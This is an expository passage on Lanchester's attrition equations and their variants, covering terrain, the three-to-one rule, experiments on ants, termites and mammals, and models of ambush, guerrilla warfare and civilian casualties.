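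Slavík and Švígler let the powers differ between the two sides, so each side has its own exponent. A side's exponent is 1, plus the power of its numbers in the equation for the enemy's losses, minus their power in the equation for its own losses. When one side is hidden and the other is in plain view, the hidden side has an exponent of 1 and the visible side has an exponent of 2. The number of survivors depends only on the two exponents and the ratio of effectiveness, so fights with very different equations can end the same way, though at different speeds.

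An exponent between 0 and 1 would reverse Lanchester's advice about concentration. With an exponent of ½, two groups of 500 that fight one after the other have a combined strength of about 45, against 32 for 1,000 men together. A general would then do best to send his army into battle in small groups, one at a time. Some fits to recorded battles give values below 1, which is a reason to doubt either those fits or the equations.

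### The logarithmic law

The last row of the table needs separate treatment, because any number raised to the power 0 is 1, so the formula for the constant no longer works. Each side now loses a fixed percentage of its own force per minute, however many enemies it faces:

dA/dt = −βA

dB/dt = −αB

The constant is α log A − β log B, which gives the logarithmic law its name. At equal effectiveness the force ratio never changes, so neither side gets closer to winning. For example, a fight that starts with 1,000 men against 500 passes through 800 against 400 and 200 against 100.

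The logarithmic law has some support from combat, although it seems odd that more enemies should do no more harm. In *On the “Logarithmic Law” of Attrition and its Application to Tank Combat* (1967), Peterson describes fights between one tank and several in north-west Europe during the Second World War. The first kill seemed to follow the logarithmic law, and the second came closer to the square law. Later kills were too rare to analyse. He also mentions that H. K. Weiss found the logarithmic pattern in the largest battles of the American Civil War.

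The laws make different predictions about the first kill. Suppose one tank meets three of the same quality, and each side's chance of losing the first tank is proportional to its loss rate in the equations. Under the square law, the lone tank is hit first three times out of four. Under the linear law, either side is equally likely to be hit first, and under the logarithmic law, one of the three is hit first three times out of four. A likely reason for Peterson's result is that three tanks are easier to spot than one, which matters most before anyone has fired. The lone tank's first shot gives away its position, and then the others can aim at it.

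The exponents 2, 1 and 0 can also be read as degrees of instability. When both sides are equally effective, the larger side's lead in men grows under the square law. Under the linear law the lead stays constant, so the winner loses more men than under the square law, but the ratio between the forces still shifts in its favour. Under the logarithmic law the lead shrinks in proportion to the forces, and the ratio stays the same. The ratio would move towards one to one only if the exponent were negative, which Slavík and Švígler exclude as unrealistic.

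### The compromise exponent of 1.5

Many battles include both aimed and unaimed fire, and analysts often settle on an exponent of 1.5. With that value, 1,000 men who destroy 500 have about 748 left. The exponent goes back to Osipov, who adopted it because the square law predicted smaller losses for the larger army than his sample of battles showed. He thought that terrain, fortifications, long fronts and crowding tend to even out the losses, and that they outweigh encirclement and high morale, which favour the larger side.

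Osipov also derived the exponent of 1.5 by supposing that a larger army stands more densely, with density rising as the square root of its numbers. Denser ranks are easier to hit, so q is ½ and the exponent is 1 + 1 − ½. The derivation shows that 1.5 is possible, but he had no independent evidence that density follows a square root.

When each side aims part of its fire and spreads the rest over an area, the exponent generally depends on the size of the forces. Aimed fire hits the same number of men however many there are, while hits from area fire rise with the number of targets. In a fight between small forces, aimed fire dominates and the exponent is close to 2. As the forces grow, area fire accounts for more of the hits and the exponent falls towards 1. Kearney and Martin propose a formula with a similar shift, in which small groups fight all against all and large ones end up in one-on-one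 combat. This agrees with another of Osipov's observations, that the square law did well for armies of up to about 75,000 men. An exponent of 1.5 is therefore better treated as an average over a range of army sizes than as a law.

### Time spent looking for targets

Riflemen who always aim can still fight under the linear law, because they first have to find someone to aim at, and the square law leaves out the time this takes.

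Searching for targets slows a rifleman more as enemies become scarce. Suppose he needs ten minutes to hit a man he has found, and finding one takes 1,000 minutes divided by the number of enemies present. With 1,000 enemies, he searches for one minute and hits a man every 11 minutes. With 100 enemies a hit takes 20 minutes, and with ten it takes 110. While targets are plentiful, he spends most of his time shooting, and the fight is close to the square law. When they are scarce, he spends most of it searching, and his rate of hits is nearly proportional to the number of enemies left, as it is under unaimed fire.

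Pincombe and colleagues model limited sight instead of search time. Each soldier sees only part of the battlefield and fires only if an enemy is there. If enemies are scattered at random, the chance that a soldier has no target is (1 − s)^N, where s is the share of the battlefield he sees and N is the number of enemies. To have a target nine times out of ten, he needs to see only 2.3 per cent of the field when there are 100 enemies, but about 21 per cent when there are ten.

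A soldier who observes 2.3 per cent of the field almost always has a target when there are 100 enemies, but only about a fifth of the time when ten are left. The survivors of a beaten force therefore become hard to find, which slows the one-sided slaughter that the square law predicts for the end of a battle.

Pincombe and colleagues found that limited sight made little difference to large armies on a battlefield of fixed size. It mattered for armies of any size if the battlefield grew with them and the soldiers stayed thinly spread. They doubted that limited sight could explain the large gaps between attrition models and real battles. The soldiers in their model neither take cover nor tell each other what they have seen, which would both change how quickly soldiers find targets.

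### Telling the laws apart

Nobody can watch p and q at work in a battle, but historians often know how many men each side had and lost. Dividing one general equation by the other gives the exchange ratio in A's favour at any moment:

B's losses ÷ A's losses = (α/β) × (A/B)^(n − 1)

Under the square law, the exchange ratio is proportional to the force ratio. Under the linear law it is constant, and under the logarithmic law it falls as the force ratio rises. If an analyst plots the two ratios for many battles on logarithmic scales, the points should fall near a line whose slope is the law's exponent minus one. The table shows what to expect when 1,000 men fight 500 of equal effectiveness.

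| Exponent | Exchange ratio at the start | Exchange ratio when the 500 are down to 250 | Larger force at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 901 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 841 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 750 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 |

The formula applies at a single moment, but records usually give losses for a whole battle. In a square-law fight to the finish, the 1,000 have an exchange ratio of 3.7. Comparing that with the starting force ratio of 2 gives an exponent of 2.9 instead of the correct 2. If the 500 retreat after losing a fifth of their men, the exchange ratio is 2.2 and the calculated exponent is 2.1. The test therefore works best on battles that ended early, or on day-by-day records of long ones.

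Differences in effectiveness are harder to account for. If the 500 are twice as effective as the 1,000, the exchange ratio at the start is 1 under the square law, which is what the linear law predicts for equal troops. Such differences would average out over many battles if they were unrelated to numbers. But an outnumbered commander has good reason to refuse battle unless his troops are better or his position is strong. If commanders choose this way, the exchange ratio can look almost the same whatever the force ratio, even if every battle obeys the square law.

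The Dupuy Institute found that the link between force ratio and exchange ratio hardly differs between battles of 1600–1900 and those of 1904–1991, and it counts this against Lanchester's contrast between old and modern war. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because armies in both periods fought with firearms, and the comparison includes none of the sword fights on which Lanchester based his account of ancient war.

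## Terrain: narrow fronts, cover and prepared positions

Lanchester restricted his square law to fighting "in the open", but defenders usually look for ground that is not open. Such ground can change the result in three ways. A narrow front keeps part of each force out of the fight, which lowers the exponent. Cover makes the defenders harder to hit, which lowers the attackers' effectiveness but does not change the exponent. Broken ground splits one battle into many small ones. A strong position, such as a walled mountain pass, often combines these effects, which makes them easy to confuse.

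### A fight in a pass

Frontage is the number of units that the ground allows a side to bring into action at once. Suppose 1,000 men attack 300 through a pass with a frontage of 100. At most 100 men on each side can fight, and the rest wait behind them to fill the gaps. With F for the frontage, the equations are:

dA/dt = −β × min(B, F)

dB/dt = −α × min(A, F)

The equations for a narrow front resemble those for duels, except that the ground, rather than the size of the smaller force, limits how many men on each side can fight at once. Once a side has fewer men left than this limit, F, several enemies can attack each of them.

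If 1,000 attackers meet 300 equally effective defenders on a front with room for only 100 men from each side, both sides lose men at the same rate until each has lost 200. That leaves 800 attackers and 100 defenders. The attackers can still replace their losses and keep 100 men in action, but the defenders can't, so their fire weakens and they kill only 50 more men. The attackers win with a loss of 250 men, compared with 46 in the open.

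The pass also gives the defenders more time. If each man scores one hit every ten minutes, the 300 last about three minutes in the open and 30 minutes in the pass. Even if they would lose on their own, defending the pass can be worthwhile if help is half an hour away.

Suppose the 300 defenders are each four times as effective as an attacker. In the open they still lose, and 800 of the 1,000 attackers survive. In the pass, the defenders kill four men for each one they lose, so when they are down to 100, the attackers are down to 200. While the attackers fall from 200 to 100, the defenders fall from 100 to about 71. Everyone left on both sides now fits into the pass, so the square law applies. The 71 defenders beat the 100 attackers, and 50 defenders survive.

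The result also follows from a constant, as in the earlier laws. A side's fighting strength is its effectiveness times S, where

S = N² if its number N is no larger than F

S = 2FN − F² if N is larger than F

A force's strength, S, grows with the square of its numbers until it fills the front. After that, each extra man adds a fixed amount. In the pass, S is 190,000 for the 1,000 men and 50,000 for the 300, so the fight is even if the 300 are 3.8 times as effective. The table repeats the calculation for other widths.

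| Frontage | Losses of the 1,000 at equal effectiveness | Effectiveness the 300 need for an even fight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 295 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 250 | 3.8 |
| 300 | 150 | 5.7 |
| 500 | 90 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 46 | 11.1 |

However narrow the pass, the 300 have to be at least 3.3 times as effective as their enemy to hold it, which is the linear-law figure. A small force that fights no better than its enemy can inflict more casualties in the pass than on open ground, but it can't hold the pass if the enemy keeps attacking.

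With rifles, the defenders can do better by leaving the pass and waiting in an arc around its exit. All 300 can then shoot at the head of the column, while only 100 attackers can shoot back. If the men on both sides are equally effective, the attackers still win, but they lose 450 men. If the exit lets only 46 attackers fight at a time, the two sides are evenly matched. The defenders still get the square-law advantage of firing all their rifles at once, while the attackers' extra men can only replace losses at the front, much as under the linear law.

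The model applies only when the attackers have no way round. At Thermopylae in 480 BCE, a small Greek force held a coastal pass against a huge Persian army until the Persians found a mountain path and came up behind it. Long-range weapons also weaken the effect of a narrow front, which limits artillery less than swordsmen because guns can fire over the heads of the men in front.

### Cover and entrenchment

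A defender behind a wall or in a trench exposes only part of his body. All the attackers can still fire at him, but more of their shots miss. If a trench leaves a third of each man exposed and hits drop in proportion, the attackers are a third as effective. The 1,000 attackers then lose 146 men in defeating the 300 defenders, instead of the 46 they would lose in the open.

The trench would have to stop 91 per cent of the hits to make that fight even. Like better weapons, cover has to offset the square of the enemy's advantage in numbers. The attackers have 3.3 times as many men, so their effectiveness has to fall to one eleventh. Against twice as many attackers, the defenders need cover that stops three quarters of the hits.

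A modest wall can nevertheless decide a fight in a pass. Since only the ratio of effectiveness matters, the 300 in the example above could be ordinary soldiers behind a wall that stops three shots in four. They win if they have both the wall and the pass, but lose with only one of them, leaving 800 attackers alive if they have only the wall and 750 if they have only the pass.

Defenders lose the advantage of cover if they leave their trench to counter-attack or let the enemy climb in with them. Good cover may also hide the defenders completely, forcing the attackers to fire blindly. This makes the attackers' fire less effective and also changes the exponent in Lanchester's law.

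### Broken ground

Woods, ravines and villages can divide a battle into separate fights. This makes little difference to the outcome if both sides divide in the same proportions. When 1,000 men and 300 men spread themselves evenly over ten valleys, each valley has 100 against 30. Under the square law, about 95 of each 100 survive, or about 954 in total, the same as in a single battle.

However, chance matters more in small fights. If terrain splits a battle of 100 against 90 into ten fights of ten against nine, Kearney and Martin's formula gives the weaker side an expected three or four wins.

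The result changes much more when one side can move more easily than the other. Suppose the 1,000 attackers stay divided among their ten valleys, while the 300 defenders know the paths and attack one valley at a time with their whole force. Since 300² is nine times 100², the defenders can destroy nine of the ten groups before they run out of men. The attackers could do the same to scattered defenders, so broken ground favours whichever side can gather its men faster.

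### The three-to-one rule

According to an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers to take a prepared position. In *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, Davis (1995) examined what the rule means for forces of different sizes.

Davis divided a front into sectors where battles run independently. A sector might be one main road through rough country, with side roads that small forces can block. For convenience, he assumed the square law within each sector. He applied the 3:1 rule to the point at which both sides lose the same percentage of their force per hour. At that point, with three attackers to each defender, each defender must be nine times as effective as each attacker.

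Part of that advantage comes from prepared positions, which protect the defenders, and part from ground that channels the attackers into places where they are easy to hit. If each triples the defenders' relative effectiveness, together they supply the factor of nine. Under the linear law a factor of three would be enough, so the same rule of thumb would imply a smaller benefit from a trench.

For a whole front the required ratio is usually lower, because an attacker can mass his forces on a few sectors and make cheap feints on the others. Write a for the share of the attackers on the main sectors and d for the share of the defenders there. If the feints cost almost nothing and neither side holds back reserves, Davis's equations give a break-even ratio for the whole front of

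3 × √(d/a)

On a front of ten sectors with 100 defenders in each, an attacker with 1,500 men sends 600 to each of two sectors and spreads the remaining 300 along the other eight. Here a is 0.8 and d is 0.2, so the break-even ratio is 1.5, which is the attacker's overall ratio. He outnumbers the defenders six to one on each main sector, and under the square law he destroys them there for a loss of about 80 men in each. Davis considers 1.5 to 1 typical of a large front such as NATO's in Central Europe during the Cold War, but adds that the three-to-one rule may still apply at several lower levels, from a corps down to a battalion.

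The attacker loses this advantage if the defenders shift their men until the two shares are equal, because the formula then gives three to one again. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the defenders can move reserves before the main sectors fall. In mobile fighting, where nobody has prepared positions, Davis puts the break-even ratio at about 0.8 or 0.9, so a slightly smaller attacker can match the defender by choosing where to fight. He concluded that defending a fixed line, as NATO planned, is feasible but needs more troops.

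#### The dispute over the evidence

American scholars argued at length about the rule in the 1980s, when they were trying to judge whether NATO could stop a Warsaw Pact attack. The political scientist John Mearsheimer relied on it. Joshua Epstein, who also criticised Lanchester's equations, challenged it using historical data collected by the military historian Trevor Dupuy. Mearsheimer questioned the data, and Dupuy defended them in 1989 in the journal *International Security*, whose editors then ended the exchange.

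The rule also has several incompatible versions. Lawrence (2009), in *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios*, traced three of them and compared what each predicts when attackers outnumber defenders three to one:

| Version | Attackers' losses compared with defenders' |
|---|---|
| US Army manual, 1958 | One third as many |
| US Army manual, 1967, for armoured forces | Equal |
| RAND, 1992, for prepared defences in mixed terrain | Three times as many |

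Lawrence then plotted force ratios against exchange ratios for 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and 628 engagements from 1904 to 1991. Neither set followed any of the three patterns. Only one battle in each set came close to the RAND prediction of three times the losses at a force ratio of three to one.

Lawrence's results are strong evidence against using the rule to forecast casualties in battles in general. They are weaker evidence against the version Davis analysed, which concerns prepared defences in a single sector, because the two databases cover battles of many kinds. Lawrence's casualty figures also include prisoners, and a beaten army may lose thousands of men by surrender after the shooting has ended. He suspects that numbers affect losses indirectly. They are one of several influences on who wins, and the way a battle ends affects how many men each side loses.

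### Knights, swordsmen and ants

Unlike historians, biologists can repeat a battle on different ground, using insects. In 1993, Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge proposed that open ground favours large groups, which can surround their enemies, while complicated ground favours strong individuals. In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023), Lymbery, Webber and Didham tested this idea in a computer game and then with live ants.

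In the strategy game *Age of Empires II*, nine strong soldiers called Teutonic Knights fought growing numbers of weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen. In *Ant warfare* (2023), their account for general readers, Lymbery and his co-authors report that the Knights could beat up to 50 Swordsmen on an empty map, and up to 70 when water barriers prevented the Swordsmen from surrounding them.

By a rough calculation, the water shifted the balance towards the Knights but left the battle much closer to open combat than to a string of duels. If the square law holds exactly on the empty map, one Knight is about 31 times as effective as one Swordsman ((50/9)² ≈ 31), so nine Knights would match about 280 Swordsmen in a series of duels. The actual figure was 70, which the frontage model gives if about 21 Swordsmen can fight at once.

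For the live experiment, the three biologists set Australian meat ants against Argentine ants, an invasive species that lives in enormous colonies. Meat ants win one-on-one fights against Argentine ants and, according to ZME Science, are almost four times as long and nearly 40 times as heavy. Twenty meat ants fought between 5 and 200 Argentine ants in a plastic container whose floor was either bare or had narrow wooden strips glued to it.

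Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips, as Franks and Partridge's idea predicts. ZME Science reports that the meat ants killed all their opponents within 24 hours in every trial, with or without strips, although they lost more of their own when they faced more enemies. The strips must therefore have done more than slow both sides equally, and must have reduced the number of meat ants lost for each Argentine ant killed.

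The meat ants' victories are weak evidence of which law applies. For 20 meat ants to beat 200 Argentine ants, each must be more than 100 times as effective as an Argentine ant under the square law, and more than ten times as effective under the linear law. Nobody knows their true effectiveness well enough to rule out either law. The strips could also have worked by narrowing the front or by splitting the battle into smaller fights.

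To separate such explanations, researchers have to watch how the insects fight as well as count the dead. In *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals*, Santarlasci, Martelloni and colleagues (2014) did both with two species of *Lasius* ant. They used one-hour experiments to study how the ants engaged each other, measured deaths in separate experiments, and modelled the battles with methods borrowed from chemistry.

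Invasive ants do especially well in disturbed places, where people have often cleared away undergrowth and debris. Based on their result, Lymbery and his co-authors suggest that putting natural debris back might help the larger native species. This remains a hypothesis, because disturbance changes much besides the shape of the ground, including food and shelter.

### Tests on other insects

Fire ants give similar results within a single species. In *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat*, Wills and Suarez (2013) staged fights between colonies of equal total weight, some with many small workers and others with fewer large ones. If an ant's effectiveness is proportional to its weight, these colonies are evenly matched under the linear law, while the more numerous colony wins under the square law.

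The large workers suffered heavier losses in open arenas, where several small ants attacked each of them at once, than in tunnels. The type of arena made no significant difference for the small workers. Wills and Suarez also trapped fire ants in the field and found more large workers below ground than above. They take this as support for the linear law, but large workers may go underground for reasons unrelated to fighting.

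These experiments support the claim that terrain affects how much numbers matter. They don't test whether losses in the open follow the square law, and we have good reason to expect that such losses don't. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, argue that three features of animal combat make numbers matter less than in Lanchester's model.

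- Strength protects as well as kills. An ant with powerful jaws is both more dangerous and harder to kill.
- Animals have to meet before they can fight. A larger group therefore gives its enemies more targets to bump into, as it does under unaimed fire.
- Attackers get in each other's way. Two ants may kill an opponent much faster than one can, but a tenth ant adds little.

To include the first two effects, they raise effectiveness, α, to a power λ and numbers, A, to a power θ, so a group's fighting strength is α^λ × A^θ. The square law has λ = 1 and θ = 2. If an individual's strength is as useful for defence as for attack, λ is 2, and if both groups' sizes affect losses equally, θ is 1. When both conditions hold, a group outnumbered four to one needs to be only twice as effective as its enemy to match it, compared with 16 times under the square law.

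In one model of crowding, an animal's risk of death is proportional to r/(c + r), where r is the number of enemies per animal. The risk levels off as r grows, and c is the ratio at which it reaches half its maximum. With c = 3 and no other changes, each member of a group outnumbered four to one has to be about 7.4 times as effective as an opponent for the group to fight evenly. That is between the 4 times required under the linear law and the 16 times required under the square law, even though the animals fight in the open and can gang up freely.

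Later experiments on termites supported part of this argument. For *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite*, Clifton, Lewis and colleagues (2022) took workers from six colonies in Costa Rica and painted their abdomens to mark their colony. They put 50 at a time into a small dish, with 40 against 10, 25 against 25 or 10 against 40, and recorded deaths over time in 27 battles. At most two of 100 termites from a single colony died when kept together for 12 hours without enemies, so fighting caused nearly all the deaths in the battles.

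For equally effective termites, the square law predicts that 40 will destroy 10 and lose only one or two of their own, while the linear law predicts a loss of ten. Larger groups had an advantage in the dishes, but a smaller one than the square law predicts. Each termite killed more effectively when its nestmates were nearby, but video recordings did not show the behaviour that Lanchester's explanation requires.

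This is a serious problem for applying the square law to animals, because the termites fought on a flat, empty surface, where the law should work best. The larger group had a real advantage, but Lanchester's mechanism didn't produce it. An analyst who looked only at which group won could easily have concluded that it did.

### Chimpanzees and other mammals

Biologists can't stage lethal battles between chimpanzees, so they study when chimpanzees are willing to fight. In playback experiments, they broadcast the calls of a strange male and watch whether a group approaches. *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* (Wilson, Britton and Franks, 2002) found that a model based on the square law predicts this willingness. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, a review of the evidence, reports that only groups with at least three adult males approached. Such experiments, combined with mathematical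 models, suggest that chimpanzees engage when they outnumber their rivals by about 1.5 to 1.

Two males already outnumber a single caller two to one, so the two figures don't obviously fit together. The caller may have silent companions, which would make caution sensible. The experiments concern decisions rather than deaths, and chimpanzees could prefer to fight with a clear majority under almost any law in which numbers help, so their behaviour is weak evidence for the square law in particular.

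Among other mammals, numbers often matter but seldom settle the outcome alone. In *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success*, Green, Thompson and Cant (2022) analysed 19 years of fights between groups of wild banded mongooses. The number of males and the age of the oldest male had the strongest influence on which group won. The researchers suggest that old males help because they have much more fighting experience.

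Larger groups of Verreaux's sifakas, lemurs from Madagascar, were no more likely to win encounters with neighbouring groups. The outcome depended instead on the location, particularly on how much the two groups' most heavily used areas overlapped there. *The role of the residence-effect on the outcome of intergroup encounters* reports these results from 759 encounters among eight groups, of which 624 had a clear winner. When an encounter ends with one side leaving, the result may depend more on how much each group values the place than on how many animals it could kill.

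*Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviews quantitative studies of contests between groups of animals. Most found that larger groups were more likely to win, several found no effect, and one found that smaller groups won more often. In that study, the smaller groups stayed close together while the larger ones were more spread out. A large group can fail to bring its full numbers into a fight even when no narrow pass or wall restricts it.

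## Ambush and concealment

A force can also offset an enemy's numbers by staying out of sight. In an ambush, hidden fighters aim at soldiers in the open, who can only fire back into the area the shots seem to come from. This combination of aimed fire from one side and unaimed fire from the other is known as the mixed law. Armstrong (2013), in *The salvo combat model with area fire*, calls it the ambush fire model and applies it to insurgents who hide in thick vegetation or among city residents.

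The American defence analyst Seymour Deitchman introduced the law in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962). He wanted to explain why governments fighting guerrillas since 1945 had needed more than ten soldiers per guerrilla to win. Part of the answer is that a government has to guard many places at once, so the war becomes a series of fights between small groups.

H. K. Weiss had already modelled such a war for the case in which both sides aim. In his model, a side's strength is its effectiveness times its total numbers times the size of its groups. This gives the square law if all its men fight in one group and the linear law if each man fights alone. Taylor (1980), in *Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare*, recounts how Deitchman tried plausible figures in this model. If the regulars had four times the guerrillas' total numbers and twice their effectiveness, the guerrillas would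 have to outnumber them eight to one in each local fight to draw. Real guerrillas had won such fights with equal or smaller numbers, so Deitchman looked for a tactic that could substitute for the eight-to-one advantage.

### Deriving the mixed law

Write G for the number of hidden fighters and R for the number of regulars. The equations are:

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rRG

Here g is the effectiveness of a hidden fighter, and r is the share of the hidden force that one regular hits per minute. Multiply the first equation by rR and the second by g, and both right-hand sides become −grRG. By the same steps as for the square law, the difference between gG and rR²/2 stays constant:

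gG − rR²/2 = gG0 − rR0²/2

The regulars' numbers count as a square and the hidden fighters' numbers do not. The fight is even when G0 = rR0²/(2g).

Suppose g is 0.1 and r is 0.0002. This value of r would fit regulars who each fire five shots a minute into a patch of 25,000 square feet, about a third of a football pitch, where each hidden man exposes one square foot. Ten hidden fighters would then evenly match 100 regulars. In the open, with an effectiveness of 0.1 on both sides, all ten would die and the regulars would lose about half a man.

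| Regulars | Hidden fighters needed for an even fight |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 200 | 40 |
| 500 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |

Doubling the regulars from 100 to 200 raises the number of hidden fighters needed from 10 to 40. By the last row, hiding no longer helps, because with 500 men on the patch, one random bullet in fifty hits somebody, the same rate as aimed fire in this example. With more men, random fire hits more often than aimed fire. Concealment therefore works best for a force that is spread thinly.

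Extra men reduce the regulars' losses but not the hidden side's. The hidden side loses ten fighters in destroying 100 regulars whether it starts with ten or fifty, though a larger ambush is quicker and surer. Against ten hidden fighters, 125 regulars lose 50 men, while 260 lose only 20. If 1,000 regulars march in ten separate columns of 100, 100 hidden fighters can match them by ambushing one column after another. If the regulars march as a single body, matching them takes 1,000 fighters.

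#### Two sources of advantage

When ten hidden fighters face 100 regulars, each regular initially hits 0.002 fighters per minute, compared with 0.1 in the open, so concealment makes him 50 times less effective. His fire becomes less effective still as the number of fighters falls, which adds another factor of two. The combined factor of 100 is exactly what ten men need to match 100 under the square law.

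Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, isolates the effect of the change of law by assuming that the regulars' first shots are as good as aimed ones. The regulars then need twice the effectiveness, or 41 per cent more men, to reach parity. Most of the benefit of an ambush therefore comes from being hard to hit from the start, and only a little from the change of law.

Taylor gives a more extreme example, in which two men hide in an area of 1,600 square feet, each exposing one square foot, and one in ten of their shots kills. If everyone fires at the same rate, the two can destroy 25 soldiers. The arithmetic is correct, but it requires the soldiers to stay in plain view until the last of them falls, without charging or running away. It also requires them to fire only into the area where the two men are hiding. If the soldiers spread their fire over four times as much ground,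 they hit a quarter as often, and a quarter as many hidden fighters can match them.

### Surprise as a delay

Ambushers usually also have some time to shoot before anyone shoots back. Suppose 100 men ambush 100 equally effective enemies, and each man scores one hit every ten minutes. If the enemies cannot shoot back for two minutes, they lose 20 men. The fight then continues in the open at 100 against 80, and 60 of the ambushers survive. A delay of five minutes would leave 50 enemies, and 87 ambushers would survive.

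Surprise can also make up for a shortage of men. For two equally effective forces, the delay that makes the fight even is

(force ratio − 1) × average time per hit

A hundred men attacking 150 therefore need five minutes of free fire, and ten minutes against 200. Few targets stay helpless for that long. In most ambushes, the victims fire back early but badly, and improve as they find cover and work out where the enemy is.

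### Skirmish, ambush and siege

Schaffer built this recovery into the equations in *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements* (1967), which he wrote at RAND, an American research institute, for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency during the Vietnam War. He covered three kinds of small fight and solved the equations for each by computer.

He calculated a soldier's effectiveness from the details of shooting. In his example, a soldier fires five rounds a minute at a man lying 100 feet away, who exposes a tenth of a square foot of his body. The shots scatter around the target with a typical error of one foot, and half of the hits disable him. The soldier therefore disables about 0.04 men per minute, or one every 25 minutes.

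#### Skirmish

In a skirmish both sides manoeuvre and aim, and neither surprises the other. Schaffer added desertion to the square law. Some men leave because comrades have fallen, and others because the enemy outnumbers them. If one man deserts for every man hit, their side loses men as fast as if the enemy were twice as effective.

When 75 men fought 50, the larger force won in all 36 combinations of effectiveness and discipline tested, though desertion changed the length of the fight and the number of casualties. When 65 fought 50, the smaller force could win if it was twice as effective, or equally effective and its enemies deserted. The square law alone gives the same winners.

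Artillery made more difference. Schaffer gave the 50 a battery of howitzers, which fired into the area held by the 75. The guns changed the winner in only one case when the 75 stood about 80 feet apart, but in every case when they stood about 25 feet apart. When the guns opened fire after a five-minute delay, the original winner won again in six of the ten cases.

#### Ambush

In the ambush model, the ambushed men reach about 95 per cent of their eventual protection within half a minute. They take longer to find the attackers, and the share of their fire that is aimed grows as 1 − e^(−γt), where t is the time since the ambush began and γ sets how quickly they recover. The equations therefore start as the mixed law and gradually turn into the square law.

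In Schaffer's model of 50 men ambushing 100, the result depended mainly on how quickly the ambushed men went from blind fire to aimed fire. Schaffer assumed that they would eventually shoot as well as their attackers. If the ambushed men kept perfect discipline, they won when they reached 40 per cent of that level within 15 minutes, or 20 per cent within five. If one of them deserted for every two hit, they generally had to reach 40 per cent within five minutes to win. Making their first return fire a hundred times weaker seldom changed the winner, as long as the ambushers kept their own discipline, because blind fire achieves so little anyway.

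Even a perfectly disciplined force of 75 men facing 50 ambushers had to reach 40 per cent within five minutes. With equal numbers, the ambushers always won unless the other side had supporting weapons.

Ambushers lose their advantage once the other side has located them and taken cover. From then on, the square law favours the larger force if it still has most of its men. Schaffer therefore suggests that a smaller force plan from the start to withdraw at about that point. In his calculations, the larger force suffered heavy losses even when the ambush failed.

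Schaffer also tested a defence that was popular at the time, mines and grenade launchers mounted on the leading vehicles of a column. In fights between equal forces, two minutes of such fire usually prolonged the battle without changing the winner. Heavy weapons that joined in after five minutes could save the column, especially if the ambushers were close together. He thought tear gas was more promising than explosive grenades, because it could force the ambushers to shoot blindly too. That would turn the mixed law into the linear law and remove most of the advantage the ambushers had gained by hiding.

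#### Siege

A siege has two stages, a bombardment and an assault. The attackers know roughly where the defenders' guns are, but the defenders do not know where the attackers are. In Schaffer's examples, the defenders lost 17 per cent of their men in ten minutes of bombardment and, depending on the attack's accuracy, 40 to 87 per cent of their artillery. The attackers lost 7 to 13 per cent of their men, or less than half that if the defenders' guns took five minutes to return fire. These figures assume the defenders are well spread out. If they crowd into a tenth of the area, they lose more than 80 per cent of their men.

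The mixed law favors the defenders during the assault, because the attackers advance in the open while each of them has to search for hidden defenders. Schaffer expects guerrillas to assault only if they have silenced the guns, can get through the perimeter and can finish before help arrives. A bombardment makes the first two conditions more likely but warns the garrison, so the guerrillas may prefer to attack without one. Once they are inside, he treats the fight as hand-to-hand combat under the linear law.

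Schaffer chose illustrative inputs and did not fit them to recorded ambushes, so his times and percentages are not forecasts. It is safer to conclude that the switch to aimed fire is important, because that result holds across a wide range of his inputs.

### What information is worth

Informers, patrols and aircraft may locate some of an army's enemies before an ambush, so part of the army's fire is aimed from the start. In the example of 100 regulars, suppose an aimed shot at a located fighter is as effective as a shot at a man in the open. The number of hidden fighters needed for an even fight then rises quickly.

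| Share of the regulars' fire that is aimed | Hidden fighters needed to match 100 regulars |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 1% | 17 |
| 5% | 29 |
| 10% | 38 |
| 50% | 74 |
| 100% | 100 |

If their opponents can aim one shot in twenty, the guerrillas need nearly three times as many fighters, because blind fire in this example starts out one-fiftieth as effective as aimed fire. A single drone that finds a few of the guerrillas could therefore undo much of the benefit of hiding.

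The gains look smaller in Kress's version, where blind fire starts out as effective as aimed fire. Instead of twice the effectiveness, the regulars need 65 per cent more if they can see a tenth of their targets, and 23 per cent more if they can see half. The value of a little information therefore depends mostly on how poor the blind fire is.

Kress also concludes that a given percentage increase in effectiveness helps more than the same percentage increase in information. In the table's example, where 5 per cent of the fire is aimed, doubling that share raises the number of fighters needed from 29 to 38, while doubling effectiveness raises it to about 45. Effectiveness matters more because better weapons improve both aimed and blind shots. But an army that starts with almost no information may be able to double it far more easily than it can double its firepower.

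Soldiers also waste fire if they know where the enemy was but not whom they have already hit. Taylor describes a model by T. S. Schreiber in which both sides begin with a complete list of enemy positions. A side that never learns which positions it has destroyed keeps firing at all of them, and its hits decline as if it were firing blindly. Perfect knowledge of the results can help a side as much as having up to 41 per cent more men. Kress finds the same figure for hiding because the equations are the same. Atkinson and colleagues therefore treat the ability to recognise live targets as a separate factor, alongside numbers and effectiveness.

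### Hiding among civilians

Insurgents often hide among civilians. In *Analytic Modeling of Insurgencies*, Kress (2014) writes Deitchman's equations so that the chance of a blind shot hitting an insurgent equals the insurgents' share of the population, and the remaining blind shots hit civilians.

Kress and MacKay (2025), in *Modeling Civilian and Militant Casualties in Asymmetric Wars*, work out what this means for civilians when a state is so strong that its own losses hardly matter. Let μ be the share of its fire that is accurately aimed at militants, while the rest falls at random on the whole population. If militants are a small part of that population, the percentage of civilians who die before the last militant does is

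(1 − μ)/μ × the militants' original percentage of the population

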